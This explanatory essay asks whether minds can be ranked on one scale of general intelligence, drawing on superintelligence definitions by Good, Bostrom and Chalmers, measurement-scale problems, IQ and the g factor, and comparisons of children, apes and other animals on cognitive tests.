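# Is "more intelligent than a human" a well-defined idea? Comparing general cognitive ability across minds

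## What the claim "more intelligent than a human" assumes

When people compare the intelligence of humans with that of animals or machines, they mean the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Writers on artificial intelligence call this general intelligence, to distinguish it from skill at a single task such as chess. Psychologists have never agreed on one definition. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, describe a 1986 survey in which two dozen experts each gave a different definition. Expert definitions do share some core ideas, and fifty-two professors later signed a common one that lists reasoning, planning, solving problems, abstract thought and quick learning.

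People ordinarily talk about this ability as a quantity. They say that one person is brighter than another, that humans are cleverer than dogs, and that a future machine may be cleverer than humans, as if every mind had a place on one line. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call this the linear model of intelligence and reject it. Whether they are right matters for forecasts of exponential growth in machine intelligence, for instance, because these plot intelligence on the vertical axis of a graph, which makes sense only if minds can be ordered by intelligence.

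### The claim as its authors put it

Chilson and Schwitzgebel trace the idea of a machine far more intelligent than us to I. J. Good, a statistician and colleague of Alan Turing. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He already had a single scale of intelligence in mind. Good (1962) had proposed starting with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard, moving up to that of a baby at many times the expense, and then reaching "the baby Newton and better" for a small further percentage of the cost.

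In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among these fields. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains the better-known definition, a mind that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Wilks (2019) quotes another version, which refers to "many very general cognitive domains" and which Bostrom concedes is vague. Wilks explains that the definition must cover many domains because computers have long outperformed humans in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess.

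The philosopher David Chalmers sorts machines into three grades. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He is candid about what this takes for granted. Unless there is such a thing as intelligence, and one can compare it between systems, the notions of AI+ and AI++ do not even make sense. He therefore proceeds on the simplifying assumption that some measure gives every system a number. (He also assumes that speed is a separate matter, so that a mind does not become more intelligent merely by running faster.)

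These definitions differ in how much they presuppose. Leaving aside the word "far", one could check a machine against Good's definition one activity at a time, without combining the results into an overall score. AI+ also requires a ranking of humans, because without one "the most intelligent human" doesn't refer to anyone. AI++ further requires a way to compare differences in intelligence, because the gap between a machine and a person must be at least as wide as the gap between a person and a mouse.

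The claim makes three assumptions, and a reader can accept one while rejecting the next. The first is that any two minds can be ranked by intelligence. The second is that the ranking can be derived from their many abilities without arbitrary choices. The third is that "how much more intelligent" means something. A list of finishing places in a marathon, for example, ranks every runner but doesn't show by how much anyone won. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that general intelligence comes in degrees, but they deny that it can be reduced to one number without arbitrariness. Chalmers assumes all three in the main part of his argument.

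### Ability profiles and dominance

The natural basis for comparing minds is an ability profile, a list of how well a mind does on each of many kinds of task. For example, three imaginary people could each be marked out of ten on three tasks.

| | Arithmetic | Navigation | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Ben | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Cal | 9 | 3 | 5 |

Ann is at least as good as Ben on every task and better on two. When one mind is at least as good as another on every task and better on at least one, it dominates the other. Dominance is the safest comparison available because it doesn't require deciding whether a mark in arithmetic is worth a mark in navigation. It requires only a way to tell who did better on each task.

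Cal is better than Ann at arithmetic but worse at navigation, so neither dominates the other. The same is true of Ben and Cal. Dominance therefore doesn't rank Cal against either Ann or Ben. This doesn't mean the pairs are tied, because if Cal were equal to both Ann and Ben, then Ann and Ben would be equal to each other, and they are not.

A total order ranks every pair of items, as the alphabet does with letters, while a partial order can leave some pairs unranked. Family descent is a partial order, since a grandmother comes before her grandson but two cousins have no order. Dominance among minds is also a partial order. A partial order can always be extended to a total one, but usually in several ways. Suppose Ann dominates Ben, and Cal is unranked against both. Cal can go at the top, in the middle or at the bottom of the list without contradicting any fact about who dominates whom. Choosing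 among these three lists means deciding how much each task counts, which is the problem of weighting.

It is easy to find real cases where one mind is better than another at some tasks and worse at others. Good wrote, in a line quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*, that the machine has the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, and man in imagination. Bostrom's example is the scientific community, which can do many things that no single human can. He denies that it is a superintelligence, partly because it does much worse than one brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that a self-driving car could not make a legal chess move, and that the best chess program could not find its way to city hall.

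Dominance can still support the claim that a machine is superhuman, if the machine is good enough. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, shows how good it would have to be. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes giving a system and a large sample of people the same tasks and recording, for each faculty, what share of the people the system outscores. Of its three hypothetical systems, one falls below the human median on some faculties, one beats the median on all ten, and one beats the best score in the sample on all ten.

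The last of these systems dominates every person in the sample. Burnell and colleagues write that the system that beats every median can match at least half of the sample. This is true for each faculty separately, but it does not follow that the system matches half of the people on all ten faculties at once. Somebody with a poor memory and an excellent sense of other people's feelings may beat it on social cognition. If the ten faculties were independent, a system just above each median would dominate only about one person in a thousand (one half multiplied by itself ten times). Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share would be higher, but it could not be much more than half. If a system is at the 99th percentile on every faculty, at most 1% of people beat it on any given faculty, so at most 10% beat it on at least one. It matches or outscores the remaining 90% or more on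 all ten.

Adding tasks to the list can never settle a mixed pair, but it can easily end one mind's dominance over another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that humans cannot detect electrical fields in water or dodge softballs while hovering in place. If the list includes such tasks, humans no longer dominate some quite simple animals. Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" excludes most of these tasks, but it requires a decision about whose interest counts.

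His "virtually all" is a sensible concession, since one odd exception should not disqualify a machine that outthinks us everywhere else. But unlike dominance, which requires being at least as good at every task, being better at virtually all tasks can rank minds in a circle. For example, suppose ten minds attempt ten tasks. On the first task they finish in order from one to ten. On the second, mind two finishes first and mind one moves to last place. On the third, mind three finishes first and mind two moves to last place, behind mind one, and the order keeps shifting this way through the tenth task. Mind one then beats mind two on nine tasks out of ten, mind two beats mind three on nine, and so on, until mind ten beats mind one on nine. This is not a problem when a single machine far exceeds all humans, but "better at virtually all tasks" cannot serve as a general ranking of minds.

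### Order, difference and ratio

Even if someone solved all this and placed every mind in a total order, the order alone would not give "far", "greatly" or "twice as" a meaning. Whether those words have one depends on the kind of scale used.

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because the runner-up may finish a second or an hour behind the winner. Any other numbers in the same order would give the same information.

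An interval scale also gives meaning to differences. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps are still equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, since 68 is not twice 50. "Twice as much" requires a ratio scale, such as weight, which has a true zero. A ten-kilogram sack is twice as heavy as a five-kilogram sack in pounds too.

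Chalmers's three grades require different scales. AI+ requires only an ordinal scale, which ranks minds by intelligence. AI++ compares the sizes of two gaps in intelligence, so it requires at least an interval scale. Chalmers also suggests that superintelligence might mean a fixed multiple of human intelligence, "100 times, say". That definition requires a ratio scale, as does saying that intelligence grows by ten percent.

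Percentiles like those Burnell and colleagues use stop distinguishing between systems at the point where these claims begin. A system that narrowly beats everyone in the sample and one that is far better both outscore 100 percent of people.

### The rescaling problem

Chess gives the clearest example of the problem this creates for claims of explosive growth. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) starts from the fact that a player could play perfectly by searching every line of play to the end of the game. No computer could complete this search, but it sets an upper limit on how well chess can be played. Suppose perfect play has an intelligence of 1 and, at each time *t* before 1, the best program available has intelligence *t*. Intelligence then rises at a steady rate and approaches 1 in finite time, without an explosion.

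We can also measure the same programs by 1/(1 − *I*), where *I* is the old score. At time *t* the best program then scores 1/(1 − *t*), which goes to infinity as *t* approaches 1. A higher old score always gives a higher new one, so both scales rank the programs identically, but the relative sizes of the improvements can differ. For programs with old scores of 0, 0.9 and 0.99, the first improvement on the old scale (0.9) is ten times as large as the second (0.09). Their new scores are 1, 10 and 100, so on the new scale the second improvement (90) is ten times as large as the first (9). The order of the three programs is therefore not enough to determine which improvement was greater.

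Chalmers raises the same problem against his own argument, which follows Good and requires each generation of machines to produce a proportionally better one. He admits that if this works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. The table below illustrates this with invented figures for a person and the first four machines in a chain. The middle column is Hutter's rescaling of the left one, and the right column is the base-2 logarithm of the middle one.

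| | Score *I*, with a ceiling of 1 | 1/(1 − *I*) | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Machine 1 | 0.75 | 4 | 2 |
| Machine 2 | 0.875 | 8 | 3 |
| Machine 3 | 0.938 | 16 | 4 |
| Machine 4 | 0.969 | 32 | 5 |

All three columns list the same five minds in the same order. In the middle column each machine scores twice as high as its maker, which is the explosion Good had in mind. In the right column each machine adds one point, so the proportional gain shrinks from 100 percent to 50, then 33, then 25. In the left column the scores are approaching a limit.

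Defining superintelligence as 100 times the human score does not help. If the chain continues in the same way, the seventh machine passes that mark in the middle column, and the ninety-ninth reaches it in the right column. No machine reaches it in the left column, because the mark there is 50 and scores cannot exceed 1.

The formal version of Chalmers's argument has the same gap. It counts a number as a measure of a capacity if the number is higher for one system than for another exactly when the first has more of the capacity. That condition is purely ordinal, but the next step compares ratios. A capacity *G* "strictly tracks" another, *H*, if moving to a system with more *G* always multiplies *H* by at least as much as it multiplies *G*. Replacing *H* with its logarithm can change whether this holds, although both versions pass the ordinal test. Chalmers remarks in a parenthesis that one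 might also require degrees of the number to correspond to degrees of the capacity "in some formal or intuitive sense", and the argument needs that requirement. He also shows how to restate everything using a narrower capacity, such as programming ability, instead of intelligence. This is a good answer to people who doubt that intelligence is one thing, but it doesn't solve the rescaling problem, because programming ability also needs a scale with meaningful ratios.

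Chalmers and Hutter both rely on intuition in the end. Chalmers restricts his argument to measures that accord well enough with our intuitive ones. Hutter finds the original chess scale more plausible, because a program at *t* + 0.001 seems only a tiny bit more intelligent than one at *t*, and perfect play seems a thousand times more intelligent than a score of 0.001, but not infinitely more. But he adds that among agents that are all close to the ceiling, a minute advantage might decide which of them survives, much as split seconds decide a race. A small lead in quality of play can therefore have enormous consequences, and ranking the players does not settle whether "how much more" should refer to the quality of play or to its consequences.

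Something outside a ranking has to determine how large the gaps between ranks are. In chess, the Elo system does this by tying rating differences to expected results. Under its model, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about three quarters of the available game points on average, whether they are beginners or grandmasters. That makes Elo an interval scale, though a rating of 2400 does not mean twice the skill of a rating of 1200. General intelligence has no agreed equivalent to winning a game.

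### Which human?

The claim also depends on which human is used for comparison, and writers choose different ones. Chalmers defines "AI" by comparison with an average person. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, another group at Google DeepMind, puts artificial general intelligence (AGI) at roughly the level of the median human. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues set it at the level of a well-educated adult, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Burnell and colleagues want to use a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, arguing that real-world tasks require knowledge that people usually get through formal education.

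The choice matters more at the upper end. Chalmers's AI+ has to beat the most intelligent human, whereas Bostrom's early definition refers to the best brains in each field, a composite of the best mathematician, the best diplomat and so on, rather than one real person. The two standards are nearly equivalent if one compares by dominance, because a machine that is at least as good as every person on every task is also at least as good as the best person on each. They differ if one compares total scores. The person with the highest total may be a mediocre diplomat, and a machine could beat that total while still doing worse than thousands of specialists in their own fields.

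Humanity as a whole is an even higher bar. In a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote from his 2014 book, Bostrom describes a machine passing the individual human baseline, then the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and only later reaching what he calls strong superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues also compare against a group, requiring an artificial superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

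They add that the experts may use only the technology of 2010. They fix a date because people can do more with tools such as textbooks and computers. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence on any task by building one and asking it. Chalmers fixes his baseline at current human standards for a similar reason, and he counts a person with a brain implant as an artificial system.

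Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any version of the standard has a principled basis. They argue that apes presumably have general intelligence too, yet nobody proposes to measure machines against apes. Genewein and colleagues consider a definition that doesn't require choosing a human for comparison, under which a system is superintelligent if it does almost as well alone as it does together with a large group of people. They set it aside, partly because it could set a much higher bar, and partly because readers could easily forget that the system would still need people to get results that people find worthwhile.

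## Two people: what IQ and the g factor measure

The idea of a single scale has its best support when both minds are human, because people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others. Charles Spearman (1904), in *General Intelligence*, gave the first statistical account of this. He tested how well 123 people, most of them English schoolchildren, could tell apart similar tones, shades of grey or weights. He then compared the children's results with their school marks or with other people's opinion of their wits. (To measure common sense in a Berkshire village school, he asked the oldest girl to rank her classmates.)

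The table gives his results for one preparatory school. "Pitch" means telling which of two tones is higher. Each number above the last row is a correlation, which is 1 if two rankings of the boys agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | | |
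| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | |
| *Loading on g* | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. Psychologists have found the same pattern in nearly every set of mental tests since, and Gignac and Szodorai put the average correlation between different abilities at about 0.45 to 0.50.

Spearman's explanation was that each result depends on one factor common to all the subjects, which psychologists now call g, plus something specific to that subject. If he was right, the correlation between any two subjects should equal the product of their loadings, where a subject's loading is its correlation with g. Factor analysis finds the loadings whose products come closest to the observed correlations. Here, six loadings reproduce fifteen correlations quite well. French and mathematics have loadings of 0.88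 and 0.75, which predict a correlation of 0.66, and the observed one is 0.67. The worst prediction is for French and pitch, where the predicted correlation is 0.59 and the observed one is 0.65.

Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in that subject that g accounts for, which is 92 percent for classics and 42 percent for music. The average over the six is 63 percent, which is high partly because four of the six are school subjects. Ian Deary wrote in The Psychologist that g accounts for about 40 to 50 percent of the variation in a varied set of mental tests. The rest comes from narrower abilities and from measurement error. A person's g score is a weighted sum of their test results, in which tests with higher loadings count for more.

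### How an IQ score is built

IQ tests combine several subtests into one total, which correlates closely with g. The first IQ scores were quotients, calculated by dividing a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplying by 100. A five-year-old who performed like an average ten-year-old scored 200. The formula does not work for adults, because test performance does not keep rising with age.

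Modern scores are based on rank. The test's publisher gives it to a large sample of people and works out what share of those of the same age a given result beats. It then finds the point on a bell curve, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, that has the same share of the curve below it. Someone who outscores half of their age group gets 100, and someone who outscores 84 percent gets 115. The shape of the curve determines how rare the higher scores are:

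| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People who score this high or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 195 | 6.3 | 1 in 8.3 billion |

These figures come from the formula for the curve, not from counting people. A sample of two thousand will probably contain nobody at 160, so even that score involves some extrapolation. The highest score we could expect anyone alive to have is about 195, which the formula gives to roughly one person in eight billion, and the world's population is only a little over that. A score of 200 would belong to one person in 76 billion. An IQ of 1,000 is sixty standard deviations above the mean, and the formula makes it rarer than one in 10 to the power of 783. If a machine outscored everyone alive, one could say that its IQ was at least 195 or so, but comparing it with humans could not show whether its IQ was 300 or 1,000.

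"Twice the IQ" has no meaning because IQ, like temperature in Celsius, has no true zero. If test publishers had chosen a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, instead of 100 and 15, people who now score 70 and 140 would score 300 and 767, and the higher score would be about 2.6 times the lower one instead of twice.

Equal differences in IQ need not be equal differences in ability, because IQ scores are based on how people rank against each other. Suppose someone built a "wealth quotient" the same way, by ranking people by wealth and mapping the ranks onto the same bell curve. The difference between 145 and 160 would be 15 points, the same as between 100 and 115, but it would represent far more money. If the richest 2 percent all doubled their fortunes, nobody's wealth quotient would change.

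### What produces the correlations

A factor can summarize correlations without causing them. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, illustrate this with thermometers and economic indexes. The readings of many thermometers rise and fall together because temperature is their common cause. An economic index also summarizes many figures that move together, but it doesn't cause companies to prosper.

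Spearman thought g was like temperature, and later suggested that it was a kind of mental energy. Other proposed explanations of g include brain size, working memory and the speed at which the brain processes information. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that a century of research has not produced agreement on any of them. Spearman's original theory was also too simple. Larger sets of tests contain correlations that g alone cannot explain, so most modern versions add several broad abilities, such as verbal and spatial ability, below g.

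The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores can correlate without a common cause. He proposed that the mind has a very large number of small, independent abilities and that each test draws on a sample of them. Two tests then correlate because their samples overlap.

A toy version needs only three abilities, A, B and C, which each person has or lacks at random, as if by tossing three coins. Test 1 uses A and B, test 2 uses A and C, and test 3 uses B and C. A person gets one point for each relevant ability, so there are eight equally common kinds of people:

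| Abilities | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All three | 2 | 2 | 2 |

People with two points on test 1 average 1.5 on test 2, while people with no points on test 1 average 0.5. Every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5. Factor analysis therefore gives a g with a loading of 0.71 on each test. This g accounts for half of the variation in scores, about as much as in real tests. Yet the three abilities are independent, and none of them affects all three tests.

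One factor can perfectly fit the correlations among three tests like these, so the toy version cannot show whether the same thing happens on a larger scale. Cosma Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, tried it with eleven simulated tests that drew on 2,766 independent abilities. In a sample of 1,000 simulated people, a single factor described 48 percent of the variation, and the scores passed a standard test for having only one common factor. The 48 percent was high by chance, as the average over a thousand repetitions was 29 percent.

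Shalizi, a statistician, also argues more generally that when all the tests in a table correlate positively with each other, it follows from algebra that they all have positive loadings on the leading factor. Finding g therefore adds no evidence for a common cause beyond the positive correlations themselves. He gets a similar factor from data on car models. It correlates with price, weight, length and horsepower, and roughly measures a car's size.

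This is a sound objection to inferring a cause from factor analysis, but "myth" is too strong a word. Shalizi himself compares factor analysis to a stopped clock, which gives no evidence of the time but may happen to be right. He also admits that Thomson's model works too well, because scores simulated from it passed a test for a single factor that real intelligence tests fail. Algebra doesn't guarantee positive correlations either. For example, students who spent more time on music could have spent less on mathematics, producing a negative correlation. Shalizi replies that psychologists now accept new intelligence tests partly because they correlate with old ones, which makes some of the pattern circular. That cannot explain Spearman's result for pitch, because there was no established intelligence test for it to match in 1904.

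Van der Maas and colleagues offer another explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities help each other grow during childhood. A larger vocabulary makes reasoning easier, for instance, and better reasoning makes it easier to learn new words. In their model each ability has its own limit, and the limits are unrelated to each other. For two abilities that help each other equally, growth stops when

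*x*₁ = *K*₁ + *m* *x*₂ and *x*₂ = *K*₂ + *m* *x*₁,

where *x* is the level of an ability, *K* is the limit it would reach alone, and *m* is the strength of the help. Suppose *m* is 0.25. A child with limits of 6 and 6 ends up at 8 and 8. A child with limits of 10 and 6 ends up at about 12.3 and 9.1, and so is better at both, despite having the higher limit in only one. Across many children whose limits vary independently and equally widely, the two abilities will have a correlation of 0.47.

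Training one ability seldom improves another, which is a difficulty for mutualism. Gignac and Szodorai describe a student who practiced recalling digits for about 600 hours and reached 106 in a row, when most adults manage about seven. But in other research, digit training failed to improve memory even for letters. Van der Maas and colleagues answer that weak links between some of the abilities are enough to make all the correlations positive. Gignac has also objected that mutualism should take years to produce the correlations, whereas g is stable from the age of three. Van der Maas and Kan dispute his premise.

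Test scores alone are unlikely to settle whether g is a single underlying ability. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, found Thomson's and Spearman's models "statistically indistinguishable", and the simplest version of mutualism predicts exactly the same correlations as a single factor with equal loadings. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of Gs*, concludes that Thomson merely restated Spearman, and calls Thomson's abilities general intelligence "sliced and diced into pieces". In Thomson's model, if one test samples 64 percent of the abilities at random and another samples 36 percent, their expected correlation is 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. The square root of each share therefore works just like a loading on g.

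He has a point about ranking people. In the toy example, a person's total over the three tests is exactly twice the number of abilities they have, which is a reasonable thing to rank people by. The models differ in what they imply about increasing g. If g is a single cause, such as the efficiency of neurons, improving it should improve every ability. If g is a count of many abilities, one would have to improve them separately, and a mind could have thousands of some kinds and none of others.

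### Separate intelligences

The American psychologist Howard Gardner rejects the idea of a single intelligence. He lists eight: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal, intrapersonal (understanding oneself) and naturalist (recognizing plants, animals and other natural kinds). Psychometricians, who study mental measurement, reply that these are not independent. Linguistic, logical and spatial abilities correlate with one another, and in Spearman's table the correlations between music and the other measures range from 0.40 to 0.63. Gardner's view is harder to dismiss for bodily skill or understanding other people, which standard IQ tests barely cover.

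The two sides disagree less than they seem to. If g accounts for half of the variation in scores on a typical test, the other half leaves plenty of room for separate talents. Spearman conceded that the best musician in the preparatory school was "far from standing high intellectually", but he saw no conflict with his theory, since a correlation is only a tendency.

### When the test changes its meaning

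IQ comparisons can fail even between humans if they come from different populations. Average scores rose by about three points a decade through the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn. If this trend is taken at face value, the average person of 1900 would have an IQ of about 70 by the standards of 2000, a score below that of about 98 percent of people and near the usual cut-off for diagnosing intellectual disability.

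Whether to take the trend at face value depends on measurement invariance. A test is measurement invariant between two groups if people with the same underlying ability get the same average score in both groups. An English vocabulary test given to native speakers and recent immigrants fails this condition because an equally able immigrant will score lower. Researchers can check for such failures by comparing gains across subtests. If a later generation scored better only because of higher g, its gain on each subtest should be proportional to that subtest's g loading.

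Intelligence tests usually lack measurement invariance across generations, meaning that equally able people from different generations can be expected to score differently. *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues, 2004) examined five tests, including a Dutch adult test used from 1967 to 1999, and found that measurement invariance between generations did not hold. *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* (Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree, 2025) studied a test that the Norwegian armed forces have given unchanged since 1954. Scores rose until 1993, mainly on puzzles made of figures, and later fell, mainly on word and number problems. Changes in g did not explain either the rise or the fall.

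Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, analyzed the scores of 1,187 children in Louisville, Kentucky, whom researchers tested between 1957 and 1999. Overall IQ rose by three points a decade, but on eight of the eleven subtests the changes were out of proportion to the loadings. After allowing for the general rise, scores on a symbol-coding task rose by about three points a decade more than expected, and vocabulary scores by about three points less. (The single-factor model fitted the data poorly, so the exact sizes are uncertain.)

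Some researchers call such gains hollow because they do not track g. Giangrande and colleagues disagree, arguing that g is a statistical construct and not intelligence itself. They note that the harm from iodine deficiency does not track g exactly either, yet nobody dismisses it. Later generations may well have become better at some kinds of thinking. *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* found that, among people with the same overall score on series-completion tests, those born later matched items at a more abstract level, so the same score reflected somewhat different ways of reasoning.

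Measurement invariance does sometimes hold. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* found that a test of reasoning with figures worked the same way in all three years studied. So the drop of about five IQ points over the decade was probably a real decline in the ability to reason with figures, although one kind of reasoning test cannot show what happened to g.

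### What g supports within one population

Within one population and generation, g ranks people, and the choice of tests has little effect on the ranking. According to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, when a large group of people takes two different sets of varied tests, the g factors from the two sets correlate highly. This is the strongest reason for saying that one person can be more intelligent than another in general, not only at particular tasks.

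The ranking is much less informative about any one task. If g accounts for 45 percent of the variation in a test and scores follow bell curves, the person with the higher g does better on that test in about 73 percent of randomly chosen pairs. If ten abilities all correlate at 0.5, one person is better than the other at all ten in only 18 percent of pairs. That is about ninety times as often as if the abilities were independent, but in the other 82 percent of pairs, each person is better at some of the abilities.

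The ranking also doesn't describe a person considered alone. Gignac and Szodorai stress that g can be found only by comparing people, because it summarizes the differences between them. They cite a study in which 101 people took nine tests on 100 occasions. When a person did better than usual on one test, they tended to do better on others that day, but these correlations between tests were weaker than those found by comparing different people. If everyone's abilities improved equally, each person's rank on g would stay the same.

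To estimate the g of something outside the human population, one has to assume that its abilities are related in the way human abilities are. Someone who is quick and accurate at arithmetic probably has a larger vocabulary than average, but a pocket calculator has no vocabulary.

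## A person and an animal: comparing across species

Most people are sure that humans are more intelligent than mice because humans can learn a wide range of things, from speaking Finnish to repairing engines, almost none of which a mouse can learn. This judgment doesn't rest on IQ tests, most of which need language, and an IQ score gives only a person's rank among other people. The gap between humans and mice is wide enough to see without an experiment, but for closer pairs, such as a chimpanzee and a small child, or a monkey and a raven, researchers have to give both the same tasks and compare the results.

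### Children and apes on the same tests

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 105 German children aged two and a half with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans from sanctuaries in Africa and Indonesia. Every child and ape attempted the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or reaching food with a stick. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution the experimenter had demonstrated.

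The children's age mattered because Herrmann and colleagues wanted to decide between two theories. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, children should lead by a similar amount on physical and social tasks. If humans mainly evolved a talent for learning from each other, children who have not yet started school should lead only on the social tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct responses, including results for some individual tasks.

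| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Tracking a reward after an unseen move | 79 | 64 | 60 |
| Tracking a reward when its container moves | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Adding quantities | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Using noise to find hidden food | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Reaching food with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
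| Understanding hints about hidden food | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Gesturing to get food | 72 | 74 | 73 |

The averages fit the second theory, but the tie on physical tasks conceals differences on individual tasks. Children did significantly better than chimpanzees on four of the ten physical tasks and significantly worse on three. The tie also depends on which tasks the battery includes. Without the stick task, which consisted of a single trial, the children would average about 73 percent and the chimpanzees 67. Without the noise task instead, the chimpanzees would lead by 69 to 66. The children's lead on social tasks depends less on which tasks are included. Removing the copying task reduces it from 38 points to 20.

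People designed and ran these tests, which may have favored the children. The children also had a parent in the room. Herrmann and colleagues reply that in earlier studies with the same social tasks, animals did not perform significantly differently with a human than with a member of their own species. They also found that the children were shyer than the apes around new people and objects, so nervousness is less likely to explain the apes' low social scores. But an ape may still learn less from watching a human than a child does.

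The study compared toddlers with chimpanzees whose average age was ten, so it does not show that adult humans and chimpanzees are equal in any ability. Herrmann and colleagues think that children's social skills let them absorb language, mathematics and tool use from the people around them. They expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few of the abilities that set humans apart. If they are right, much of an adult's lead over a chimpanzee comes from other people, including earlier generations. That makes it hard to say whether to credit the lead to the individual mind or to humanity, which is why Genewein and colleagues had to specify which technology their human experts may use.

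Other researchers have since given the battery to more species and found surprisingly small differences. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were largely comparable to those of the apes. *The lemur baseline* found that lemurs, which have much smaller brains, did not differ substantially from monkeys and apes in many respects, although the sample was small. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. These animals may really be similar in the abilities the battery measures, or the battery may be too coarse to separate them. In many tasks an animal chooses between two or three places, so guessing alone earns a score of 50 or 33 percent, which leaves less room for species to differ.

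### The chimpanzee Ayumu

Ayumu, a chimpanzee at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute, is the most famous example of an animal beating adult humans at a mental task. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa flashed five numerals on a touchscreen for about a fifth of a second and then covered them with white squares. Ayumu touched the squares in numerical order on about 80 percent of trials, while university students managed about 40 percent. But Ayumu had practiced far more than the students. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns later trained two people on the task, and both matched his accuracy.

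Differences in practice also complicate a newer comparison, in which chimpanzees and people touched four visible numerals between 1 and 19 in order. According to *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* (2023), Ayumu and another chimpanzee, Cleo, responded in about 0.7 seconds. Untrained adults took about 1 second when all the numerals had one digit and 1.5 seconds when all had two. Two other chimpanzees showed a pattern similar to the humans'. Some chimpanzees are very quick with numerals, but neither experiment shows that chimpanzees have a better memory than people with the same training.

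### Ranking many species

A single experiment can favor one species by accident, so it helps to check whether the same animals do best in many different experiments. In *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006) collected published results for 24 primate genera (groups of closely related species, such as the macaques). The results came from 30 procedures of nine kinds, including pulling food off a bent wire and picking the odd object out of three. In one procedure, chimpanzees and macaques watched an experimenter hide food in one container of each of eight pairs. After a delay, the chimpanzees chose correctly 87 percent of the time and the macaques 61 percent.

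Deaner and colleagues then calculated one overall number for each genus. These numbers agreed with the separate experiments in 194 of 229 comparisons between two genera, or 85 percent. Great apes ranked significantly above every other group of primates. No genus was significantly better at one kind of problem than expected from its overall number.

This is the best evidence that a single ranking can describe a large group of animal minds, at least roughly. But the 85 percent measures how well the numbers fit the experiments Deaner and colleagues calculated them from, not how well they predict new ones. It is also not a share of variation, although Amici (2012) describes it that way. The analysis left out procedures on which all genera performed alike. It included no humans and no social problems, and every problem required sight. Deaner and colleagues call the idea of ranking animals on a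 one-dimensional scale of intelligence "flawed". They think some primates are better at a wide variety of problems, but they cannot tell whether this comes from one general ability or from several that evolved together.

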